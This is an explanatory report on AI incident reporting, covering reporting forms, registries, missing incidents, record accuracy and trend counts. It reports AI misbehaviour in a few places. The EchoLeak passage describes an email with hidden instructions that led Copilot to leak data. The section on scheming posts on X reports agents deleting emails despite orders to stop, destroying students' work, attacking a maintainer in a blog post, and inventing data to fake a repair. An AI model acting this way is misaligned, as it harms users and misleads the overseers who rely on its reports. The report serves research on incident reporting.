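| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No | No | No |
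| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | 19 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
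| AIID | All of these | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | All of these | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | All of these | 7 | 29 | 21 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to publication, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. The last criterion is loose, since a system needs only some process for sharing reports with parties such as affected vendors or governments. Anthropic and Google both meet it, though there is little sign that developers warn their competitors.

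The number of fields ranges from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's, but it is a poor measure of how much a form collects. The OECD's framework covers more than MITRE's form with just over half as many fields. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 kinds of information, while AIID's 19 cover 9. AIID needs less technical detail because its editors work from published documents.

The classification systems are also incompatible. The researcher in example A would choose a type of flaw for Google, an attack tactic for 0DIN and a broad domain, such as security, for AVID. On OpenAI's content form, the researcher would give the type of harm. All these answers could be correct, but a recipient can't convert one into another without going back to the description. AVID's rebuild partly addresses this by allowing several classifications on the same record, including an organisation's own.

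Reporters can also have trouble telling whether a form is meant for them. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bug bounty, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. OpenAI had more than one channel for the same kind of problem. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

A more serious gap is that, of the twelve, only AIID's form had guidance on child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be a crime even when a researcher only means to document what a model produced. Google's programme does, however, send researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

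These results are somewhat dated. Longpre and colleagues looked at seven of the systems in July 2025, three more in August and September, and Google's form and OpenAI's content form in January 2026. On March 25, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It may suit example A better than either of the OpenAI forms in the table. AVID has since narrowed its scope and changed how people can submit reports. The field counts for OpenAI and AVID are best read as a record of 2025 and early 2026.

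### What a recipient needs to act

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including staff at seven AI developers. The developers explained that a model's name gives them too little information. "Claude", for example, refers to several families of models, each with its own versions and modes. People use them through Anthropic's website, its programming interface (API), or another company's product, such as Cursor.

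Each of these differences can affect whether a flaw appears. A developer's own website usually adds a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives with every conversation, while API users may get the model without it. If the researcher in example A writes only that "Claude complied", Anthropic might test the researcher's prompt on its website, see a refusal and close the report, even though the prompt still works through the API. Developers therefore want the version and the access route. They also want the reporter's location, because different laws may apply.

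The recipient also needs steps to reproduce the flaw. A list of actions may be enough for ordinary software, but for an AI model the exact wording of the prompt and the number of attempts also matter. A prompt that worked twice in three attempts is a different finding from one that worked twice in three hundred, and a developer who tries it only once may not see the flaw in either case.

Finally, recipients need to know whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Developers have to act at once if the researcher has posted the prompt on social media, because an embargo is then pointless, but they have time to prepare a proper fix if nobody else knows. Coordinators also wanted to know which other organisations the reporter had told, to avoid duplicating work.

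Most of the twelve systems collect the model's name, but they either leave the version and access route to an open text box or don't request them. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about public disclosure. The lack of this question on the other forms is the easiest gap to close, because the reporter always knows the answer and can give it in a word or two.

Most reporters can't provide some other details. Academic researchers pointed out that an outsider usually can't tell whether a fault came from the training data, the system prompt or something else, especially in a closed system. A compulsory question about the cause would produce guesses. Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option. A blank or "unknown" is more useful to a recipient than a confident wrong answer.

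### What agent incidents require

The gaps are wider for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, email accounts or programming environments. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public databases don't hold enough information to work out why an agent caused harm. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot can copy the conversation, but an agent may read dozens of pages and take many actions that its user never sees.

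Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. *Cognitive errors* are failures in carrying out the task, in which the agent overlooks or misreads something, makes a bad choice or performs an action incorrectly. This last term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

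EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that a single email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it, and it has a CVE number. The public notices describe what could happen but not why Copilot followed the instructions. Its filters may have missed the email. The model may have treated the hidden instructions as the user's, or identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

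To tell the explanations apart, Ezell and colleagues would need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs.** These record everything that went into and came out of the agent and its parts. In this case they would include the email, any prompts passed between components, Copilot's output and the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a task before acting.
- **System details.** These include the exact version, its settings, its documentation and a history of changes. For EchoLeak, an investigator would want to see how the defences worked before and after the repair.
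- **Tool information.** This covers which tools the agent could use, what each one allowed it to do, and any errors that came back. It matters whenever an agent has more access than the task requires. In one case from 2024, an agent with access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable.

AIID, AIM and AVID don't systematically collect any of this, because they depend on what others have published or volunteered. Adding fields to their forms wouldn't solve the problem, because logs can contain private emails, passwords and trade secrets, and often only the developer has them. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose two levels of access. An incident report would contain the exact version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete log and give it to investigators who needed it.

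That works only if the log still exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored none of this data. By the time a journalist learns of an agent's failure and a registry records it, the developer may have deleted the log.

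Even complete logs have limits, because a model's chain of thought doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. Investigators can treat it as evidence but not as proof. An important part of the framework is also untested. The analysis of EchoLeak uses only public information, so it shows which records are missing but not that they would identify the cause. The argument about the databases doesn't depend on that, because without a log an investigator can't even rule explanations out.

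### Short forms and useful forms

Reporters want shorter, less detailed forms than recipients do. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would put people off, and Majumdar writes that almost all of AVID's early submitters had trouble with its long form. MITRE deliberately limited the number of required fields, according to IT Brew, but its form still has 15 by Longpre and colleagues' count, more than any of the others except CISA's. These studies didn't measure how many people start a form and give up, so the size of the effect is unknown.

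A short form also causes problems later. If a report lacks the model's version, the recipient has to write back to ask for it, but an anonymous reporter may have left no address. The recipient may then set the report aside, and the reporter may not file another after hearing nothing back.

Collections can ease this conflict in several ways. FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues propose, requires six fields and offers up to 30. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it shows people only the questions relevant to their case. 0DIN asks for a summary first and requests details only after telling the researcher that the flaw is in scope, so nobody writes a long report about an ineligible flaw. It also pays more for better reports, which gives researchers a reason to include details. Paying for reports is harder for a non-profit registry, and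 it wouldn't help the person in example B, who has been harmed and isn't looking for a bounty.

AVID's solution is a tool that drafts a structured report from the page at a given web address. This saves typing, but the tool can't supply details that the page lacks. If a blog post about example A omits the models' versions, the report will too, unless the researcher adds them by hand.

The most efficient thing a developer can ask for may be the conversation's identifier. OpenAI lets users include one when they send feedback, and can then look up the logs itself. The person in example B wouldn't need to know which version of the chatbot had answered, or what a system prompt is. But only the company that holds the logs can use the identifier, so a reporter who goes to AVID or CERT/CC still has to write out the details.

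## Which incidents never reach the registries?

The registries hold only a fraction of the harm that AI systems do, because many events drop out long before anybody fills in a form. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an event has to meet to become a public record:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
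4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition.

A news-based registry can usually pick up an event only after a journalist has covered it. An event has to pass every step to become a record, so the losses compound. If half the events that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would become records. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they vary with the kind of harm.

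Example B, the case of harmful chatbot advice, has a good chance of reaching a registry. The person knows that they were hurt and that a chatbot gave the advice, and they probably still have the conversation. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case with a very poor chance, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal. Comparing thousands of applications would reveal the pattern, but no applicant can do that, and the lender may replace the model before anyone tries.

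### Slow and private harms

Registries can also miss harm that builds up gradually, because there may be no single event to report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes a definition from AIAAIC under which an incident is a "sudden" event that becomes public. AIAAIC also accepts longer-running controversies, but a gradual harm becomes a controversy only if someone raises it.

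The effect is visible in the 1,331 incidents involving people under 18 that Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor (AIM), 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use had 79, and desensitisation, which also had its own category, had none.

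Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking of AI's harms to children. A fake nude image that spreads through a school is a distinct event that parents, police and journalists can recognise, but growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and rarely produces anything a newspaper could report.

Slow harms enter the registries when they end in a sudden event. One case in the collection involves a fourteen-year-old who spent several months in a relationship with a chatbot character before he died by suicide. People examined those months because he died. If another teenager gradually withdrew from friends in the same way but survived, there would probably be no event to record.

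The collection also contains no accounts from children themselves. Every incident came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, so an incident cannot enter the collection if the child tells no adult.

Mengesha and colleagues give a rough idea of how much private harm might be missing. They estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their search of AIID found six individual cases, plus composite records that covered between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations by a language model's estimate.

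The estimate of 4 million starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to American users of all the main chatbots, then multiplied by the proportion of undesired answers in OpenAI's own tests. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the proportion is probably too high for ordinary ones. One person could also account for several conversations, and an undesired answer doesn't always lead to injury. Even if the true figure is much lower, it could still far exceed the number of cases that anyone has described individually.

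### Failures that stay inside organisations

Sometimes people notice a failure and know that AI caused it, but have no reason to tell anyone outside their organization. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) discusses AI systems that manage telephone networks. Such a system might cause congestion or give one group of customers slower service. The customers would notice only a bad connection. The operator's engineers might trace the fault to the AI system, but publishing a report could damage the operator's reputation and expose it to legal claims. It would also take staff time, and competitors could learn from the report without publishing their own.

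A tool that collects news articles can't find an event that was never reported outside the company. Indian law wouldn't necessarily require the company to disclose it either. The rules that Agarwal and Nene examine require operators to report security incidents and breaches of personal data, and a badly managed network may involve neither. Agarwal and Nene give mostly hypothetical examples and few documented cases. That is hard to avoid when they argue that companies don't document these failures publicly, but it means nobody can say how common the failures are.

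Near misses are even less likely to become public. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), organisations differ widely in how they log failures they catch in time. Healthcare AI and content moderation have no reporting system as standardised as aviation's confidential one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, also notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

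ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 hospital staff about AI errors, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about eleven people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

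The survey is small and not representative. ECRI published it alongside an appeal for people to report such errors to ECRI, and the announcement doesn't explain how ECRI chose the respondents, so the results can't show how often AI fails in healthcare. But an error that affects a patient's care is the kind of event AIID would consider, and few such errors make the news. Most respondents had jobs that involve looking for problems, yet 35% were unsure. If those respondents can't tell whether an AI output was wrong, a patient probably can't either.

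ECRI collects reports directly from health workers, so it doesn't depend on the press. Since 1972 its Problem Reporting Network has offered them a free, confidential channel for problems with medical devices and other technology. In August 2026 ECRI added an explicit route for suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. Its clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report, then tell the submitter what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators a hazard report with advice on reducing the risk.

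This gives ECRI two advantages over a news-based registry. A nurse can report an error that no journalist would write about, and an engineer can look into the cause while the hospital still has the equipment and perhaps the data. But outsiders can't read the original reports, so they depend on ECRI's judgement about what to publish. The route for reporting AI incidents is also too new to assess, and it can't capture errors that health workers don't recognise.

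### Misbehaviour that journalists don't cover

Many publicly visible failures never get reported in the news. Journalists prefer stories that are new or emotive, or that involve serious harm to a person. They may not cover a coding agent that deletes a stranger's files, particularly once other agents have done the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, but offers this only as a suspicion, without measurements.

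People do post about such failures online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of *scheming*, by which they mean an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with a word for deception or an expression of alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation, because they wanted transcripts to examine.

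| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. A coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. The highest score, 8, went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected a change it had offered.

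To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The researchers had tried nine models on these same 52 posts and kept the best, so 0.77 is probably a little high. More importantly, the model judges posts much as an expert would, and a fake screenshot can fool an expert too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they suggest contacting the people who posted as a further check.

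The evidence is also weaker than the total of 698 incidents suggests. About three-quarters of them (516) scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. Under the scoring guide, posts get that mark when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are some doubts about credibility. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more.

Posts on X also leave gaps. They probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent AI in schools and hospitals, because X's users lean towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Employees often can't share transcripts from work. It can also be hard to tell scheming from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this could explain several of the most harmful cases. Nobody can estimate from the posts how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions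 went well.

According to the paper, AIID contained "only a small fraction" of the 698 incidents, but the paper doesn't give a number or separate the incidents AIID overlooked from those its editors would have rejected. The deleted emails would probably qualify for inclusion. In another case, an agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a user's software and invented data to make the repair look real. If the user noticed this before relying on the data, AIID's editors might well call it a product error. The study is good evidence that the registries miss this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of the missing cases they should have included.

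### Events outside the English-language press

Even after a newspaper covers an event, someone has to find the article. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to AIID, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to look for coverage in other languages.

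Older figures show that AIID's sources were narrow. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters, counting all anonymous ones as one, accounted for more than 70% of its incidents. The most common outlets among its source reports were all American or British, led by the *Guardian*, The Verge and the *New York Times*.

AIID had no field for the country at that time, but AIAAIC did. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 424 were tagged only with the United States, compared with 59 for the United Kingdom, 53 for China and 21 for India. Some of this imbalance is probably real, since American companies build many of the systems used worldwide. But India has far more people than the United States, and it seems unlikely to have had only a twentieth as many incidents. The local Hindi or Tamil press may cover an incident in a small Indian town without any registry contributor seeing the story.

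Later collections can inherit the problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* used English-language searches and relied on AIID's English summaries for some events elsewhere. Neither it nor Jiao and colleagues' study recorded the country of each incident, so neither shows how large the imbalance is in its own data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A local firm that causes the same harm with its own software is less likely to appear in them.

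### Records that readers can't find

An incident can pass all these steps and still not appear in a search. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined what American policymakers could learn from the registries about harm to workers. On August 1, 2024, AIM returned 600 incidents, while the set Ledford built from AIID had 57. The two searches had little in common, so these counts don't show that AIM covers workers ten times as well.

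| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | US incidents since January 2023 | The complete database of 721 incidents |
| Method | AIM's automatic label for affected workers | Seven search terms, followed by a manual check |
| Possible future harm | Included (35% of results) | Excluded |
| Result | 600 incidents | 57 incidents |

Without the future threats, AIM's total would fall to about 390. AIM's label would still cover people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure at technology companies, whereas Ledford left out AIID incidents about the internal management of AI companies. The OECD has since changed AIM's process, so the same search might give a different result now.

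Labour incidents were hard to find in AIID because it had no filter for workers, so Ledford had to guess which words the articles would use. Searching for "scheduling" found six incidents, all relevant. "Compensation" found 33, but only 11 were about labour, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. The search would have missed any case whose articles used none of the seven terms. The available labels didn't help much either. They could show that an eating disorder helpline used a chatbot, but not that the chatbot had taken over the emotional work of human staff.

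AIM's label made searching easier, but the results still depended on what journalists chose to cover. Incidents affecting workers were concentrated in the arts and entertainment, where actors and writers had been on strike over AI. Ledford thinks such sectors are probably over-represented. Actors can usually get media coverage of a dispute about AI more easily than warehouse workers can.

### Do the registries represent "public incidents"?

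The registries can reasonably reply to part of this criticism that they never claimed to cover everything. The AI Incident Database's account of its early methods says the database should be considered representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. AIAAIC's definition also requires an event to become public, and the OECD describes its records as incidents and hazards that the media have reported. By that standard, the registries haven't failed when they miss a fault that a telephone company kept to itself.

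AIID's incidents are drawn from the media, but that doesn't make them representative of media coverage. Richards and colleagues write that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media to AIID, and that almost all of the reports are in English. This is their judgement, and they don't give a count. It fits what is known about how articles arrive, because a few contributors who mostly submit what they happen to read won't produce a balanced sample of the world's press. AIID is better described as a collection of the public incidents that its contributors and editors came across.

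AIM doesn't depend on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents there, not including hazards, when AIID had 1,460, but part of the difference comes from duplicates and articles about general problems. When they searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 records. After they removed the duplicates and composite stories, only three individual cases remained, compared with six in AIID. They had to use AIM's filters to download the records, so some cases may have been there under other labels. Even so, someone who wanted every public case from that year would have had to search both registries, and couldn't be sure of finding them all.

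## How accurate are the records, and can their counts be read as trends?

An AIID record can follow every rule in the editors' guide and still be hard to count. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and repeatedly found unclear dates, uncertain boundaries between events, harm spread over a whole population, and facts they could not check.

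### Problems within a single record

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In AIID's Incident 101, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious last day, because some families lost their children to foster care. Under AIID's rules, editors enter a substitute date when the day of the event is unknown, so the date field mixes dates of harm with dates of lawsuits and publication.

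Some incident dates are missing or wrong. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026. At least three have no date. The entry on Google's failure to warn millions of people of the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey is dated February 3, 2023, three days before the earthquake.

It can also be hard to decide how many incidents a case should count as. The Dutch case could be one incident or one for every family, and AIID treats it as one. The 2026 batch has one incident for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and two for scammers who sent AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to two Florida households. Both decisions are reasonable, since the bans came from one malfunction and each scam had its own victims. But a count of incidents gives the two dog scams twice the weight of the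 8,000 bans.

Estimating the number of individual harms from incident records is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID records of deepfake investment scams in 2025 and used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the records covered. The estimate ranged from 23 to 970,166.

AIID can record repeated failures of the same system as variants, but editors need enough detail to tell the events apart. News stories about car crashes often lack that detail, so Incident 711 covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbot failures are even harder to record separately, because a model with millions of users can give thousands of people much the same wrong answer, and no editor could record each one.

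Other incidents have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. This may have harmed public debate, but it isn't clear that it harmed any single viewer. AIID includes such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

Finally, editors can't verify many of the claims they record. Sometimes the company has the missing fact but hasn't published it, or nobody has it because the system kept no logs or someone destroyed them. Causation is especially hard to verify because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. In example B, the case of harmful chatbot advice, nobody can replay the events without the chatbot. A law requiring companies to report wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

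AIID's editors mark unproven claims mainly by hedging the titles of incidents. In the title of Incident 1528, for instance, a surgical navigation system "was alleged to have contributed" to a patient's stroke. This works well for people who read the records, but it doesn't help anyone who downloads the database and counts rows, because an allegation and a court finding each take up one row.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the classification schemes built on AIID, deals with uncertainty more directly by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". It also keeps the supporting passage and the annotator's reasoning. CSET's scheme, which classifies harms, was revised repeatedly to make annotators more consistent, but they still disagreed, partly because it is hard to know whether an intangible harm happened. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, these schemes covered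 188 and 214 incidents, each less than a third of the database.

### Labels from a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids this bottleneck by having a language model label every incident. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600 incidents. Simon Mylius built the tool, and his *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes the original version. The model first read the source reports, summarised the incident and chose categories for the type of risk and its cause. In a separate step, it rated the severity of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the articles had led to mistakes. It also wrote a short justification for each label.

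Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later, more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled ten incidents independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared eight language models' labels with this consensus. For severity and legal risk level, it measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

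The two humans scored only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. Several models matched or beat the human scores for severity, cause and broad type of risk. The models did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every set of labels.

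This is encouraging, but matching human agreement is a weak standard for severity ratings. If two careful people agree only a little better than chance, a model can match them and still produce ratings that a third person would dispute. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because the team compared the humans with each other but the models with the consensus, which should contain fewer individual errors. The team also tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so it plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

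Two of the tracker's pages describe its validation differently. *How is AI harming us?* states that no systematic validation study is complete, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page of individual incidents claims agreement comparable to that between two experts and says an article is forthcoming. Both pages say to treat trends as indicative.

That advice applies to some of the tracker's published findings. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents at the "unacceptable" EU risk level has grown every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025. The models had the most trouble with this label, and 4% of a few hundred incidents is little more than a dozen, so a few wrong labels could create or erase the trend. The tracker also reports a growing share of intentional harm. Labelling errors are less likely to affect that finding, since every model labelled causes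 well, but it still depends on which incidents AIID's contributors chose to submit.

### Merged registries

In October 2026 the site ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records from seven existing collections. According to Heute, an Austrian newspaper, the collections include AIM, AIID, MITRE ATLAS, and others on misbehaving models and on AI hallucinations in court cases. City Update, a Düsseldorf company that develops AI products for businesses and other organisations, runs the site. Every record links to an original source. The company says it also separates vendors' statements from the accounts of people affected and from independent investigations.

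Heute warns that 25,824 records don't mean 25,824 different or independently confirmed incidents, because several records can describe the same event. Merging makes this duplication worse than it was in any of the original collections. Suppose a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented. The merged register could hold four records of that brief, with one from AIID, one from the collection of court cases and two from AIM. AIM would have two because the court punished the lawyer a month after the first articles appeared, when AIM's four-day window had already closed.

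Merging collections also raises the share of records about events that were already well known, because an obscure event that only one collection picked up still has a single record.

Duplicates are hard to remove because AI incidents have no shared identifier like the CVE numbers used to match entries across software security databases. A program could compare dates, companies and links, but collections may date the same event differently and cite different newspapers. The program will miss most of the duplicates if it matches too strictly, but will combine separate events, such as two robotaxi crashes, if it matches too loosely. Composite records, such as an article about a dozen chatbot cases, overlap with many others without duplicating any of them.

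The total of 25,824 can't be used as a count of events, but a merged register still saves a lot of work for someone who wants to find every public case of a certain kind and is prepared to read the results. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that so much harm goes unrecorded that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

### What makes up a count

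Even a registry with perfect records and no duplicates would leave a harder problem. The number of incidents in a registry depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

People who ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous usually want to know the middle term, but a registry's count gives only the product of all three.

A hypothetical registry records 200 incidents in a year when people use a kind of AI system 1 billion times. The next year it records 300 incidents in 3 billion uses. The count has risen by 50%, but the recorded rate has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 incidents per million uses.

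The halving is in recorded incidents, so whether the systems became safer depends on the share of harms that reached the registry. Suppose that share was 10% in the first year, so there were 2,000 harms, or 2 per million uses. The table gives four possibilities for the second year, each producing exactly 300 records.

| Share recorded in the second year | Actual harms | Harms per million uses | Compared with the first year |
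|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 0.5 | A quarter of the rate |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1 | Half the rate |
| 5% | 6,000 | 2 | The same rate |
| 2.5% | 12,000 | 4 | Twice the rate |

All four rows are plausible. The share could double if the registry hired another editor, or fall to a quarter if journalists lost interest in a familiar kind of failure. Nobody can tell from the 300 records which row is true, even if they know the exact number of uses.

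There is one helpful feature of the arithmetic. To find the change in the harm rate, an analyst doesn't need to know how large the recorded share is, only how much it has changed:

change in harm rate = change in count ÷ change in uses ÷ change in recorded share

In the example, the count grew by a factor of 1.5 while uses tripled. If the registry recorded the same share of harms each year, the harm rate fell by half (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5). This holds whether that share was 10% or 0.1%, so a registry that misses nearly all harms could still reveal a trend, provided it misses the same proportion each year.

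### Published trends

The AI registries almost certainly don't miss the same proportion of incidents each year. The most widely available figures for AIID come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and notes that the annual number stayed under 100 until 2022.

The rise to 362 incidents in 2025 is smaller if measured from a different 2024 total. *When AI goes wrong* (2025), published by The National in July 2025, put the 2024 total at 265, which makes the rise 37%. The two 2024 totals most likely differ because editors kept adding events from that year after the lower one was published. Editors are now adding 2025 events in the same way. Of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 37 are dated 2025. If the annual totals go by the date of the event,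 these additions raised the 2025 total by about a tenth.

A trend also looks steeper than it should if it starts from a year with an artificially low count. TIME reported that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, although it added that part of the rise came from greater media attention. AIID took in few reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to limited data collection, not to a real decline in incidents.

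Editors' interests also affect what AIID records. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and then worked backwards through the local press. This search was valuable because English-language registries usually miss such events, but it also made Kosovo's share of recorded incidents jump in 2026. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The same caution applies to the size of whole batches. AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026, but the later increase to 148 partly reflects how much old material the editors worked through.

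AIM's figures depend on news coverage and the OECD's software rather than on the interests of a few editors. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The software changed in November 2024, and OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for incidents before then, so a graph that spans that date may partly show the change of method.

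The OECD often uses shares instead of counts. On AIM's website, OECD staff note that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share has fallen because AI news as a whole has grown faster than coverage of incidents. It is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how much other AI news is published. If companies announced twice as many products and journalists covered them all, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news without any system becoming safer.

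The OECD's paper on media trends has the same limit. Among its 14 themes, some take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. If privacy accounted for 20 of 100 records one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share would fall from 20% to 15% even though the number of privacy records grew by half. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a theme's falling share that the problem is shrinking.

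### The denominator problem

Incident counts lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that this is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. A rising count could reflect more failures, better detection or wider deployment, and each cause calls for a different policy.

It is often unclear what the denominator should be. For deepfakes, it could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a deepfake could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the useful figure would be the number of decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

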